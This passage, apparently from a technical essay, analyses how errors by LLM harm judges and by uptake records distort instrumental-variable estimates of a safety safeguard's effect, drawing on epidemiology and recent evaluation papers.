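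The researchers eventually chose to have people check only the passages that the model flagged, 0.8% of the total. They estimated that this approach had a sensitivity of 0.926 and assumed that human review would remove all false positives. The loss of power was then minimal, and they avoided an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 hours of reading.

A developer who runs every prompt in both arms needs a different calculation, because the test compares the two responses to each prompt. Li shows that the relevant quantity is the correlation between the change in the judge's verdict and the change in the true outcome. The square of that correlation is the value of a judged pair relative to a correctly labelled one, provided that the expected change in the verdict is proportional to the change in the outcome. With a correlation of 0.6, for example, 1,000 judged pairs are worth 360 correctly labelled ones.

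The next table applies these formulas to the judges from *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, again for the unpaired test and assuming that each judge errs equally often in both arms. The results for the two Qwen models are rough because they would change considerably with a small change in the models' specificity.

| Judge | Youden's index | Wald estimate (truth: −0.20) | Reduction in harm rate (truth: 40%) | Cases needed, relative to true labels |
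|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge | 0.70 | −0.14 | 23% | 2.3 times |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.81 | −0.16 | 27% | 1.7 times |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.52 | −0.10 | 25% | 3.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | −0.03 | 35% | 11 times |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.05 | −0.01 | 27% | about 50 times |

Although Qwen2.5-7B misses most of the harm, it gets closer to the true percentage reduction than the HarmBench classifier because it raises so few false alarms. It is still a poor choice for most purposes because it makes the difference between the arms look close to zero and needs 11 times as many cases.

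### A single estimate can still be too large

Attenuation describes the average of many tests, so a single estimate can still be too large. *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) criticises researchers for claiming that their estimate must be too small because errors were equally common in both groups. To show how often this claim fails, the paper simulates studies of 10,000 people, with errors in the record of who was exposed to a risk and none in the outcome. In one setting, the true risk ratio was 1.5 and the average estimate was 1.28, but 19% of the estimates were above 1.5, and 9% were below 1, which would wrongly suggest that the exposure lowers risk.

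Random sampling can push an estimate up by more than misclassification pulls it down. The errors also vary by chance, so even a judge that is equally likely to miss a harmful response in either arm will probably miss a somewhat larger share in one of them in any particular test.

In the running example, with 1,000 cases per arm, only about 1% of tests would give an estimate larger than the true effect. With 100 cases per arm, about 24% would. The problem is worse if the developer pays attention only to statistically significant results, because an estimate from such a small test has to be fairly large to be significant. With 100 cases per arm, about two-thirds of the significant estimates would exaggerate the effect. So judge errors don't guarantee that the true effect is at least as large as a significant estimate from a small test.

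### What has to be equal

The attenuation result requires that, for responses with the same true label, the judge's error rate does not depend on assignment:

$$P(Y'=1 \mid Y=y, Z=1) = P(Y'=1 \mid Y=y, Z=0) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

This is what *non-differential error* means here. The judge can still make a different number of mistakes in each arm. Per 1,000 cases, the example judge makes 176 mistakes in the safeguard arm and 160 in the control arm, because the arms contain different numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Equal overall accuracy in the two arms would not show that the condition holds.

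Medical researchers often define the term in terms of a patient's actual exposure. For example, *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* requires that outcome error rates among patients with the same characteristics be the same whatever their true exposure. In a test with imperfect uptake, exposure corresponds to uptake, but the Wald estimate compares cases by assignment. Jiang and Ding show that even when judge errors depend on uptake, the only error rates needed to recover the complier effect are those for each combination of assignment and true outcome.

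If the judge's errors depend on uptake, its error rates will normally differ between the arms, because uptake does. Suppose the judge catches 95% of harmful responses when the model has not run the policy check, but only 80% when it has, perhaps because the language of the check makes a response look responsible. In the safeguard arm, 17 of every 24 harmful responses include a check, so the judge's sensitivity is about 0.84. In the control arm, only 1 in 40 does, so its sensitivity is about 0.95. Hiding the assignment from the judge would not solve the problem, because the errors depend on the text of the response.

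The mix of prompts can have a similar effect. Li shows that a judge's error rates can be equal for each individual task without being equal overall, and vice versa. For example, a safeguard might prevent blatant harms but leave subtle ones. The remaining harm in the safeguard arm would then be harder to spot, so the judge's overall sensitivity would be lower there, even if it treated every individual prompt the same way in both arms.

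Suppose a judge has one pair of error rates for compliers and another for the remaining prompts, and each pair is the same in both arms. The judged harm rates of always-takers and never-takers then cancel, just as their true rates do, so the Wald estimate equals the complier effect multiplied by the judge's index *among compliers*. If that index were 0.50, a true complier effect of −0.20 would be estimated as −0.10, even if the judge were nearly perfect on every other prompt.

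Li also shows that a judge of this kind can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, a safeguard prevents harm on 20 and causes harm on 10 others. If the judge's index is 0.30 on the first group and 0.90 on the second, it will record, on average, 6 fewer harmful responses in the first group and 9 more in the second. The safeguard would appear to have increased harmful responses by 3, when it actually reduced them by 10.

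## Errors in recording whether the safeguard was applied

The denominator of the Wald estimate also depends on labels. To learn whether the model ran the policy check, the developer looks for it in the response or the reasoning before it, usually with a text search or another LLM judge. The search can miss a check that takes up only a few words, or count a mere mention of the policy as a check. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) discusses the audits that AI-labelled treatments need.

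To isolate the effect of these errors, we again assume that every harm label is correct. In both arms, the record of uptake shows 85% of the checks that the model runs (its sensitivity) and shows no check in 95% of the cases without one (its specificity). Its Youden's index, r<sub>D</sub>, is therefore 0.85 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.80.

### Why the estimate grows

Recorded uptake follows the same kind of straight line as the judged harm rate. If *d* is the true uptake rate in an arm and *d′* the recorded one,

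$$d' = r_D\,d + (1 - \text{specificity}_D)$$

In the safeguard arm, recorded uptake is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.77, and in the control arm it is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.13. The constant cancels in the difference, so the recorded first stage is 0.64 instead of 0.80. The numerator of the Wald estimate doesn't use the record at all, so it is still −0.16:

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{d'_1 - d'_0} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{r_D\,(d_1 - d_0)} = \frac{-0.16}{0.64} = -0.25$$

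The estimate is 25% too large because the developer attributes the same fall in harm to fewer checks. The instruction increases the share of cases in which the model runs the check by 80 percentage points, but the recorded increase is only 64 points.

In *On Mis-measured Binary Regressors*, DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno (2015) write the result as the true effect divided by one minus the sum of the two error rates. This divisor is again Youden's index. They note that the inflation is the same whether or not uptake is related to other causes of the outcome. It would therefore be no smaller if the model ran the check on randomly selected prompts.

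Errors in recording who received an intervention can be large. *Bounding program benefits when participation is misreported* (Lin, Tommasi and Zhang, 2024) cites research in which three US surveys missed 23%, 35% and 50% of food stamp recipients. If nobody falsely reported taking part, a 50% miss rate would double a Wald estimate of the programme's effect.

Dividing by a number that is too small can give an impossible answer. In the running example, the estimate would be below −1 if r<sub>D</sub> fell below 0.20, but no safeguard can lower a harm rate by more than 1. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) used random assignment as an instrument for a behaviour that LLM graders scored. Four of their estimates were above 1, but only one (1.16, with a standard error of 0.06) exceeded 1 by more than sampling error. Scoring errors might explain such values, but so might sampling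 error or a failure of the exclusion restriction.

Errors in the uptake record also distort the relative effect. The earlier method for estimating the compliers' harm rates now gives 0.19 with the check and 0.44 without it, when the true rates are 0.20 and 0.40. The developer would report that the check lowers harm by 57%, when the true reduction is 50%.

The errors don't affect a test of whether the safeguard has any effect, because the developer can run that test on the assignment effect alone. However, they make the confidence interval for the safeguard's effect unreliable. An ordinary 95% interval would contain the true effect in about 65% of tests with 1,000 cases per arm, and almost never with 10,000 per arm.

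Errors in recording whether the safeguard was applied also make it harder to detect a failure of the instrumental-variable assumptions. Jiang and Ding prove that non-differential errors in uptake weaken the conditions the data must satisfy, whereas errors in the outcome do not. These uptake errors still cannot explain the violation in the flu vaccination experiment, because the vaccination record would need a sensitivity of at least 8.7, and sensitivity cannot exceed 1.

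### Why ordinary comparisons shrink instead

Researchers usually learn that errors in recording a treatment make the treatment's effect look smaller. The EU food safety authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives this as the usual result of non-differential errors in exposure, with some exceptions. The rule concerns studies that compare exposed people with unexposed people, where the errors place some members of each group in the other.

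The as-treated comparison in the running example shows this. With perfect records, the harm rate is 0.28 lower in checked cases than in unchecked ones. In the imperfect record, 94% of the cases recorded as checked were actually checked, as were 14% of those recorded as unchecked. The two groups therefore differ in true uptake by 0.81 instead of 1, and the gap in harm shrinks proportionally to 0.23. This happens to be closer to the complier effect of 0.20, because the recording errors offset part of the bias from comparing different kinds of prompts.

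The Wald estimate avoids this mixing because it sorts cases by assignment. Recording errors leave the harm rate in each arm unchanged and shrink only the recorded difference in uptake. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007) describes the same effect in epidemiology. An ecologic study uses only group averages, such as the disease rate and the fraction of people exposed in each of several towns. Non-differential errors in exposure bias comparisons between individuals towards zero, but they bias comparisons between such groups away from it. The two arms of a randomised test correspond to two towns, so the Wald estimate is also biased away from zero.

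An instrument removes the bias from *classical* error in the exposure, which is unrelated to the true value and so cancels in the first stage. Instruments are also commonly believed to remove measurement error altogether. *Mendel's laws, Mendelian randomization and causal inference in observational data* (2020), an article on using genetic variants as instruments, calls it well known that instrumental-variable estimates are unbiased when the exposure has non-differential error, a claim that holds when the error is classical.

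Like a yes-or-no harm verdict, a yes-or-no record cannot have classical error, because mistakes can only lower a true yes or raise a true no. The average error is −0.15 when the model runs the check and +0.05 when it doesn't. Since the model runs the check more often in the safeguard arm, the average error there is −0.13, compared with +0.03 in the control arm. This makes the estimated first stage 0.16 too small.

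Turning a graded measure into a yes-or-no one can inflate the estimate even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose checks can be brief or full, and the instruction moves 40% of prompts from no check to a brief one and another 40% from no check to a full one. If the developer counts only full checks, the first stage is 0.40 and the Wald estimate is −0.40, because the harm prevented by brief checks is attributed to full ones. Counting both kinds gives −0.20. Jiang and Ding derive the factor that relates an estimate based on a cut-off to one based on the full scale. If a brief check counts as one step and a full check as two, average uptake rises by 1.2 steps, and the estimated effect is −0.13 per step.

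### Errors in both labels

If the judge's harm labels are also imperfect, the numerator shrinks by r<sub>Y</sub>, as before, while the denominator shrinks by r<sub>D</sub>. The result is Jiang and Ding's theorem, rearranged:

$$\text{Wald estimate} = \frac{r_Y\,(p_1 - p_0)}{r_D\,(d_1 - d_0)} = \frac{r_Y}{r_D} \times \text{complier effect}$$

With both kinds of error, the estimate in the running example is −0.112 / 0.64 = −0.175. This is closer to the true effect of −0.20 than the estimate with either kind alone (−0.14 or −0.25).

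The table gives the Wald estimate for several combinations, assuming as before that each label's error rates are the same in both arms. The true effect is −0.20 throughout.

| Harm labels | r<sub>D</sub> = 1 | r<sub>D</sub> = 0.80 | r<sub>D</sub> = 0.60 | r<sub>D</sub> = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels (r<sub>Y</sub> = 1) | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| HarmBench classifier (0.81) | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
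| Invented judge (0.70) | −0.14 | −0.175 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (0.52) | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.26 |

When the two indices are equal, the biases cancel and the estimate is correct, even if both labels are poor. In the example, the indices for the HarmBench classifier and the uptake record are nearly equal. Improving only the harm labels would then make the estimate worse, moving it from −0.20 towards −0.25.

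The developer can therefore tell the direction of the bias just by knowing which index is larger. Someone who knows that the harm judge is imperfect but has never examined the uptake record has no basis for calling the estimate conservative.

### When one judge produces both labels

To save money, a single judge can read each response once and report both whether the model ran the check and whether the response is harmful. Its errors on the two questions may then be correlated. For example, official-sounding language might lead it both to record a check that never took place and to overlook harm.

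In an ordinary comparison, such errors can seriously bias the estimate. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* treats independence as a separate property from being non-differential. Errors are *independent* if a mistake in one label does not make a mistake in the other more or less likely. In the paper's example dataset of 33,007 patients, taking statins after a heart attack multiplies the odds of another one by 0.57. Adding errors that were both differential and dependent changed the odds ratio to 1.12, making a protective drug look slightly harmful.

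Dependence between the judge's errors on the two labels can by itself make a useless check appear to reduce harm. Suppose half of 1,000 cases have a check, and 40% of responses are harmful with or without it. The judge has the running example's error rates for each label, and neither label's error rates depend on the true value of the other. But its mistakes coincide as often as those rates allow, so every false record of a check comes with a "harmless" label and every missed check with a "harmful" one. The judge would then label 37% of the recorded-checked responses harmful and 57% of the others. An as-treated comparison would estimate that the check reduces the rate of harmful responses by 0.21.

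The Wald estimate would still be zero. It uses only four averages, and none of them combines the two labels:

$$E[Y' \mid Z=1], \quad E[Y' \mid Z=0], \quad E[D' \mid Z=1], \quad E[D' \mid Z=0]$$

The first two depend only on the error rates for harm, and the last two only on those for uptake. If each label's error rates are equal across the arms, the factor r<sub>Y</sub>/r<sub>D</sub> holds no matter how often both labels are wrong on the same case. Jiang and Ding's theorem assumes independent errors, but the formula holds without that part of the assumption.

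When mistakes about the check and mistakes about harm coincide, they change the share of cases recorded as both checked and harmful. This affects the estimates of compliers' separate harm rates and the tests of the instrumental-variable assumptions, which both use that share. Using one judge for both labels also puts the equal-rates condition at risk, because seeing a check may make the judge more lenient about harm.

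### Errors in recorded assignment

The developer's log of the coin toss could also be wrong. Suppose a fault in the log means that 10% of the cases recorded in each arm really belong to the other. With perfect labels for harm and uptake, the recorded arms look like this:

| | Recorded safeguard arm | Recorded control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.256 | 0.384 | −0.128 |
| Uptake | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

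Mixing the arms shrinks both differences to 80% of their true size, so their ratio is still −0.20. Jiang and Ding prove that, in large samples, the ratio is always unaffected if the errors in the log are non-differential, meaning that they are unrelated to uptake and harm. A developer who reported the assignment effect instead would understate it by 20%.

The estimate also becomes less precise, because the same sampling error is divided by a smaller first stage. With 1,000 cases per arm, the standard error rises from about 0.025 to 0.031. If the log were nearly random, the first stage would be close to zero and the estimate would be useless in any test of realistic size.

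Non-differential error is more plausible here than for the other two records because the developer can log the coin toss before the model answers. The assumption would fail if a script worked out the assignment afterwards, for instance by looking for the instruction in transcripts that cut off long conversations. No correction is needed if the log is right but the software sometimes fails to insert the instruction, because the affected cases count as extra never-takers or always-takers, and dividing by the first stage already accounts for them.

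### The Wald estimate as an upper bound

So far, the uptake record has had the same error rates for every kind of prompt. Lin and colleagues show that these rates can vary, and can even be related to harm, as long as the errors are independent of assignment. Always-takers and never-takers then have the same recorded uptake in both arms, so they do not affect the first stage. The estimate equals the complier effect divided by the record's index *among compliers*. If that index were 0.50, the estimate would be −0.40, however accurate the record was for everyone else. The estimate has the right sign if, among compliers, each kind of error occurs less than half the time.

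Since an index cannot exceed 1, the error can only make the recorded first stage too small. *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment* (2021) therefore treats the absolute size of the recorded first stage as a lower bound on the share of compliers. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Mismeasured Endogenous Treatment* (Ura, 2017) uses the same reasoning to bound the complier effect without assumptions about the record's accuracy. In absolute value, the complier effect is at least as large as the assignment effect, because the share of compliers cannot exceed 1, and at most as large as the Wald estimate. In the running example, the bounds are 0.16 and 0.25.

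The Wald estimate is not always the tightest upper bound, because the arms may differ in ways that total uptake doesn't show. For example, the share of cases recorded as checked and harmful might fall while the share recorded as checked and harmless rises. These changes partly cancel in the first stage, but together they are evidence of more compliers than the first stage alone suggests. In the running example, both shares rise, so the tighter bound equals the Wald estimate of 0.25.

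Ura's bracket requires outcomes to be recorded correctly. With the judge's harm labels, the developer would calculate a bracket from 0.112 to 0.175, which excludes the true effect of 0.20.

### When recording errors depend on assignment

The upper bound also depends on the errors being independent of assignment, an assumption that Lin and colleagues acknowledge other researchers have questioned. *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables* (Haider and Stephens, 2020) shows how this assumption fails in common economic data. Researchers often use changes in the income limit for a public benefit as an instrument for eligibility, and determine who is eligible from incomes reported in surveys. Most mistakes about eligibility involve people with incomes near the limit, so the error rates change when the limit moves.

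Haider and Stephens compared survey and tax records for 8,031 single people. Raising a hypothetical income limit from a low level to a high one increased true eligibility from 39.1% to 87.2% and recorded eligibility from 40.4% to 87.7%. The recorded rise was 47 percentage points instead of the true 48, which would make a Wald estimate 2% too large. If the error rates at the lower limit had also applied at the higher one, the recorded rise would have been 41 points and the estimate 16% too large. When the limit changed near either end of the income range, recorded eligibility moved by more than true eligibility, so the Wald estimate would have been too small.

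The instruction in the running example could easily change how visible a check is. The next table keeps the true uptake rates at 0.90 and 0.10 and varies the record's sensitivity and specificity by arm, listing sensitivity first.

| What happens | Safeguard arm | Control arm | Recorded first stage | Wald estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 0.85, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.95 | 0.64 | −0.25 |
| Instructed models announce a check, even when they skip it | 0.98, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.99 | 0.86 | −0.19 |
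| Stock phrases about policy look like checks in the control arm | 0.85, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.51 | −0.32 |
| Instructed models check where the record cannot see it | 0.10, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.95 | −0.04 | +4.6 |

In the second row, the instruction makes real checks easier to find and also produces false ones. Both effects raise recorded uptake in the safeguard arm, which makes the estimate too small. The last row shows the sign reversal that Jiang and Ding warn about, although here the estimate's impossible size would reveal the problem.

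The errors must differ between the arms when the control arm cannot receive the safeguard, because the developer knows that uptake there is zero and can record it without mistakes. Jiang and Ding's example is a trial in Indonesia that gave vitamin A supplements to some villages, while the others had no access to them. Only the safeguard arm can then have false records of uptake, so these no longer cancel between the arms and instead make the first stage larger.

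Suppose the software supplies the policy text only in the safeguard arm, where the model runs the check in 80% of cases, and the assignment effect is still −0.16. With the original error rates, recorded uptake is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.69, so the estimate is −0.16/0.69 = −0.23, while true uptake would give −0.16/0.80 = −0.20. If specificity fell to 0.40, false records would exactly offset the missed checks and the estimate would be correct. At any lower specificity, the estimate would be too close to zero. If the record missed some checks but contained no false ones, the estimate would always be too far from zero.

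## Judge errors that differ between the arms

An instruction to run a policy check can change how a response reads as well as whether it does harm. A model that has just consulted its policy may explain a refusal at length, or surround a harmful answer with warnings, and either could change how often the judge errs. The judge's error rates would then differ between the arms, and the estimate could be biased in either direction. What follows assumes that uptake is recorded without error, so the first stage is 0.80 and all of the bias comes from the harm labels.

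### What the difference adds to the estimate

Write Se for the judge's sensitivity and *f* for its false positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful (one minus the specificity). With 1 for the safeguard arm and 0 for the control arm, the judged harm rates are

$$p'_1 = \text{Se}_1\,p_1 + f_1(1-p_1), \qquad p'_0 = \text{Se}_0\,p_0 + f_0(1-p_0)$$

If the judge applied the control arm's error rates to both arms, the judged difference would be the control arm's Youden's index times the true difference, as before. But in the safeguard arm the judge flags an extra Se<sub>1</sub> − Se<sub>0</sub> of the harmful responses, which are a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of that arm, and an extra *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>0</sub> of the harmless ones, which are the rest. Adding these gives

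$$p'_1 - p'_0 = r_{Y,0}\,(p_1 - p_0) + p_1(\text{Se}_1 - \text{Se}_0) + (1 - p_1)(f_1 - f_0)$$

where *r*<sub>Y,0</sub> is the index in the control arm. Schultzberg derives the same expression, written with specificities, for LLM judges that compare two versions of a product. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gets there by subtracting the judge's bias in one arm from its bias in the other. In the running example with equal error rates, the judge overstates harm by 0.128 in the safeguard arm and 0.08 in the control arm. The difference of 0.048 is exactly what separates the judged effect of −0.112 from the true −0.16.

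Unlike the shrinkage, the two added terms can change the sign of the estimate, and they remain even if the safeguard has no effect. The guidance for *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for assessing bias in studies of workplace exposure, likewise warns that differential misclassification can bias an effect estimate in either direction.

### Why false positives matter most

In the running example, 24% of responses in the safeguard arm are harmful and 76% are harmless. Raising the judge's false positive rate in that arm by 10 percentage points therefore moves the assignment effect by 0.076, while the same increase in sensitivity moves it by only 0.024. This gap widens as the safeguard prevents more harm. If it prevented all harm, the judge's sensitivity in that arm would not matter.

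This problem is serious for current models because they rarely do harm. The earlier safeguard halves harm from 1% to 0.5%, which the example judge would measure as a fall of 0.35 percentage points if its error rates were the same in both arms. A rise in the false positive rate from 20% to about 20.35% would cancel that fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, the developer would need about 200,000 hand-labelled harmless responses from each arm.

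Sensitivity matters more when the outcome is common, as in Schultzberg's example, where the judge looks for good answers and 65% of the new version's answers are good. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for the old version, but is 3 points less sensitive to the new version's good answers. A genuine improvement of 2 points then looks like a decline:

$$0.85 \times 2.0 - 0.65 \times 3 = -0.25 \text{ points}$$

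Schultzberg also calculates how often the judge's scores would favour the old version if the true improvement were 1.6 points. With 1,000 tasks per arm, this would happen 58% of the time. With 10,000, the same formula gives about 76%, because a larger sample reduces the random error that sometimes offsets the bias.

*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulates how both kinds of error bias an odds ratio. With perfect specificity, a sensitivity of 0.975 among vaccinated people and 0.925 among unvaccinated people made the ratio about 9% too high, so the vaccine looked weaker than it was. Swapping the two sensitivities made the ratio 4% too low. When specificity was 0.99 in both groups, the vaccine looked too weak in every scenario, whichever group had the higher sensitivity. False positives this rare would matter much less in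 a Wald estimate. If equally common in both groups, they would lower Youden's index by only 0.01 and barely shrink the effect.

### Four versions of the running example

In every row of the next table, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 in the control arm, where it measures a harm rate of 0.48. The rows differ only in the judge's error rates in the safeguard arm, except that in the last row the safeguard also has no effect.

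| Judge in the safeguard arm | Sensitivity, specificity | True harm rate | Judged harm rate | True complier effect | Wald estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the control arm | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.368 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| More false positives | 0.90, 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.482 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Even more false positives | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.520 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| More missed harm, fewer false positives | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.220 | −0.20 | −0.325 |
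| Fewer false positives, useless safeguard | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.420 | 0 | −0.075 |

A specificity of 0.65 in the safeguard arm erases the effect, and 0.60 makes a useful check look harmful. To find the break-even point, set the two judged rates equal:

$$f_1 = \frac{0.48 - 0.90 \times 0.24}{0.76} = 0.347$$

Above that false positive rate, the estimate has the wrong sign. No change in the judge's sensitivity in the safeguard arm could reverse the sign here, because even if the judge caught every harmful response in that arm, the estimate would only move from −0.14 to −0.11.

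The estimate of −0.325 comes from a judge that is worse in the safeguard arm, with an index of 0.50 instead of 0.70. There it misses more harm and raises fewer false alarms. Both changes lower the judged harm rate, so a worse judge does not always make a safeguard look weaker.

The useless safeguard may be the most worrying example. With 1,000 cases per arm, about 77% of tests would show a statistically significant benefit that does not exist, and larger tests would show one more often. The developer might not be able to detect the problem from the data, since even the reversed estimate of +0.05 can pass all the tests of the instrumental-variable assumptions described earlier.

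*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data, though on exam questions, not safety. Two LLM judges read the reasoning that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave for their answers to biology questions. Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen, but the judges' labels put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Each judge recognised nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but only about 75% of Gemma's. Because both models were right more than 70% of the time, their judged scores depended mostly on this recognition rate (the judge's sensitivity), and the decomposition attributes nearly all of the reversal to it. The judges did not see the final answers, so part of the gap may come from how fully each model wrote out its reasoning.

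### Equal overall quality is not enough

A developer might hope to rule all this out by showing that the judge is equally good in both arms. That depends on what "equally good" means. If Youden's index is the same in both arms, any difference in sensitivity must equal the difference in false positive rates, and the decomposition reduces to

$$p'_1 - p'_0 = r_Y\,(p_1 - p_0) + (f_1 - f_0)$$

The last term can still outweigh the true effect. Jiang and Ding use this case to show that the Wald estimate can have the wrong sign. If the index is positive and equal in both arms, and the false positive rate is higher in the treated arm than in the control arm by more than the judged effect, the true effect is negative even when the estimate is positive.

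This happens when a judge is more likely to call a response harmful in one arm. Suppose it flags every harmful response in the safeguard arm but has a specificity of 0.70 there, which keeps the index at 0.70. The estimate in the running example is then −0.015, which is close to zero. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85 in the control arm, which also gives an index of 0.70, the estimate would be +0.05.

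Chouldechova and colleagues make the same argument about red teaming, where testers often use one judge to compare the safety of different AI systems. In their example, half of all attacks truly succeed against both system A and system B, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured attack success rate is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of A's harmful responses and 90% of B's, with false positive rates of 16% and 30%. The judge's index is 0.60 for both systems, so the apparent gap of 0.14 comes entirely from the difference in false positive rates.

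Judge errors can differ between models. In one published study, two types of judge often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for harm, but rarely did so with other models. Errors can also differ between attack methods. Some attacks add meaningless strings of text to confuse the target model, and the model may then produce garbled answers that judges wrongly count as successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method. In a randomised test of a safeguard instruction, the model with the instruction and the model without it are in effect two systems.

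A single accuracy figure for all responses is even less informative. Crayton checked an automatic scorer that detects invented facts, using six models' answers about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. The scorer's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916 over 288 responses, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting the models. Each way of prompting had only 48 responses, so chance could explain much of that range.

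The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which Crayton compared a follow-up message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge with a neutral request to reconsider. By the scorer's labels, the confident message raised the rate of invented facts by 9.3 percentage points. By the reference LLM's labels, it raised the rate by 2.3 points, which could have been chance. The scorer therefore overstated the effect by about 7 points relative to the reference, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8 points.

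A simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows that a more accurate judge can give a worse estimate. In the simulated drug trial, an AI model reads the notes of 10,000 patients and records whether each had a side effect. The drug's true coefficient is 1.0.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
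| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two annotators with almost the same accuracy lead to opposite conclusions about how risky the drug is, and both conclusions are further from the truth than the one from the random annotator. These estimates are logistic regression coefficients, which measure effects in log odds, so the decomposition of the Wald estimate does not apply to them directly. But the pattern also holds for differences in rates. In the simulated population, the drug raises the rate of side effects by about 0.20. Random flips would reduce the measured increase to 0.14, and the two unequal sets of miss rates would change it to about 0.08 and 0.27.

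Yang and Wang then used eight LLMs to rescore the essays from a real randomised trial of a school literacy programme. The models' scores gave estimated effects from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the original human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the human one. A model that compresses score differences equally in both arms would also give a smaller effect, so the smaller estimates do not prove that the models' errors differed between the arms.

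### Fixed error rates and a changing mix of responses

A judge's error rates can differ between the arms just because the mix of responses differs. Suppose the judge catches 95% of blatantly harmful responses but only 60% of hedged ones, which give harmful help along with warnings and disclaimers. These rates are the same in both arms, and so is the false positive rate of 0.20. In the control arm, 90% of harmful responses are blatant. In the treatment arm, the policy check prevents much of the blatant harm but also leads the model to hedge, so the blatant share falls to 40%.

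| Per 1,000 cases | Safeguard arm | Control arm | Share the judge labels harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant harm | 96 | 360 | 0.95 |
| Hedged harm | 144 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Harmless | 760 | 600 | 0.20 |
| All responses labelled harmful | 330 | 486 | |

The judge's overall sensitivity is 0.915 in the control arm and 0.74 in the safeguard arm. The Wald estimate is (0.3296 − 0.486) / 0.80, or about −0.196, which is very close to the true −0.20 only because two errors nearly cancel. Ordinary shrinkage alone would have brought the estimate to −0.143, and the hedged harm that the judge misses adds about −0.053. That addition is harm the safeguard made harder to detect but did not prevent. The estimate would have been −0.16 if the blatant share had fallen only to 70%, and −0.23 if it had fallen to 10%.

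Fiedler also reports a lucky result from real data. On engineering questions, one judge's labels gave the correct difference of 1.2 percentage points between the two models because the judge had underestimated the accuracy of both by roughly the same amount. A correct comparison therefore does not show that the judge is reliable. The next safeguard may change the mix of responses differently, and the errors may not cancel.

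Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove the general result for AI agents, which a judge grades by reading a record of their actions. Even if the judge cannot tell which agent it is grading, and its error rates on each kind of record are the same for every agent, its average error rates depend on the mix of records each agent produces. They cite an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third.

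Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote does not fix this problem, as Ameur and colleagues also point out. If the repeated verdicts are independent, voting makes the judge more accurate on any kind of response it already judges correctly more than half the time. With three votes in the example above, sensitivity would rise to 0.99 for blatant harm and 0.65 for hedged harm, and the false positive rate would fall to 0.10. The judge would be more accurate on every kind of response, but the estimate would move away from the truth, from −0.196 to −0.223.

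Doctors have long known this problem as the *spectrum effect*: a test's accuracy varies with the people who take it. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* with a hypothetical swab test that detects tuberculosis bacteria above a fixed level. They calculate that the test would find 68% of cases among people who seek care for symptoms, 55% among people with a cough and 33% in the population as a whole.

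According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), a medical test typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is less common. If judges behaved the same way, a working safeguard would produce the pattern behind the estimate of −0.325, and tests of the safeguard would tend to exaggerate its effect. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a safeguard also changes how the model writes its harmless responses.

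Those harmless responses could easily push the estimate the other way. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of plain refusals but 50% of detailed safe answers, like the advice on safer injection that Anthropic's grading flagged. If a third of the harmless responses in the control arm are detailed, the false positive rate there is 0.20. A check that encourages the model to offer safe alternatives might raise the detailed share to two thirds and the false positive rate to 0.35, which is enough to hide the effect of a check that works. If a useless check instead made harmless responses curter, cutting the detailed share to one in nine, the false positive rate would be 0.10 and the estimate would show the non-existent benefit of −0.075.

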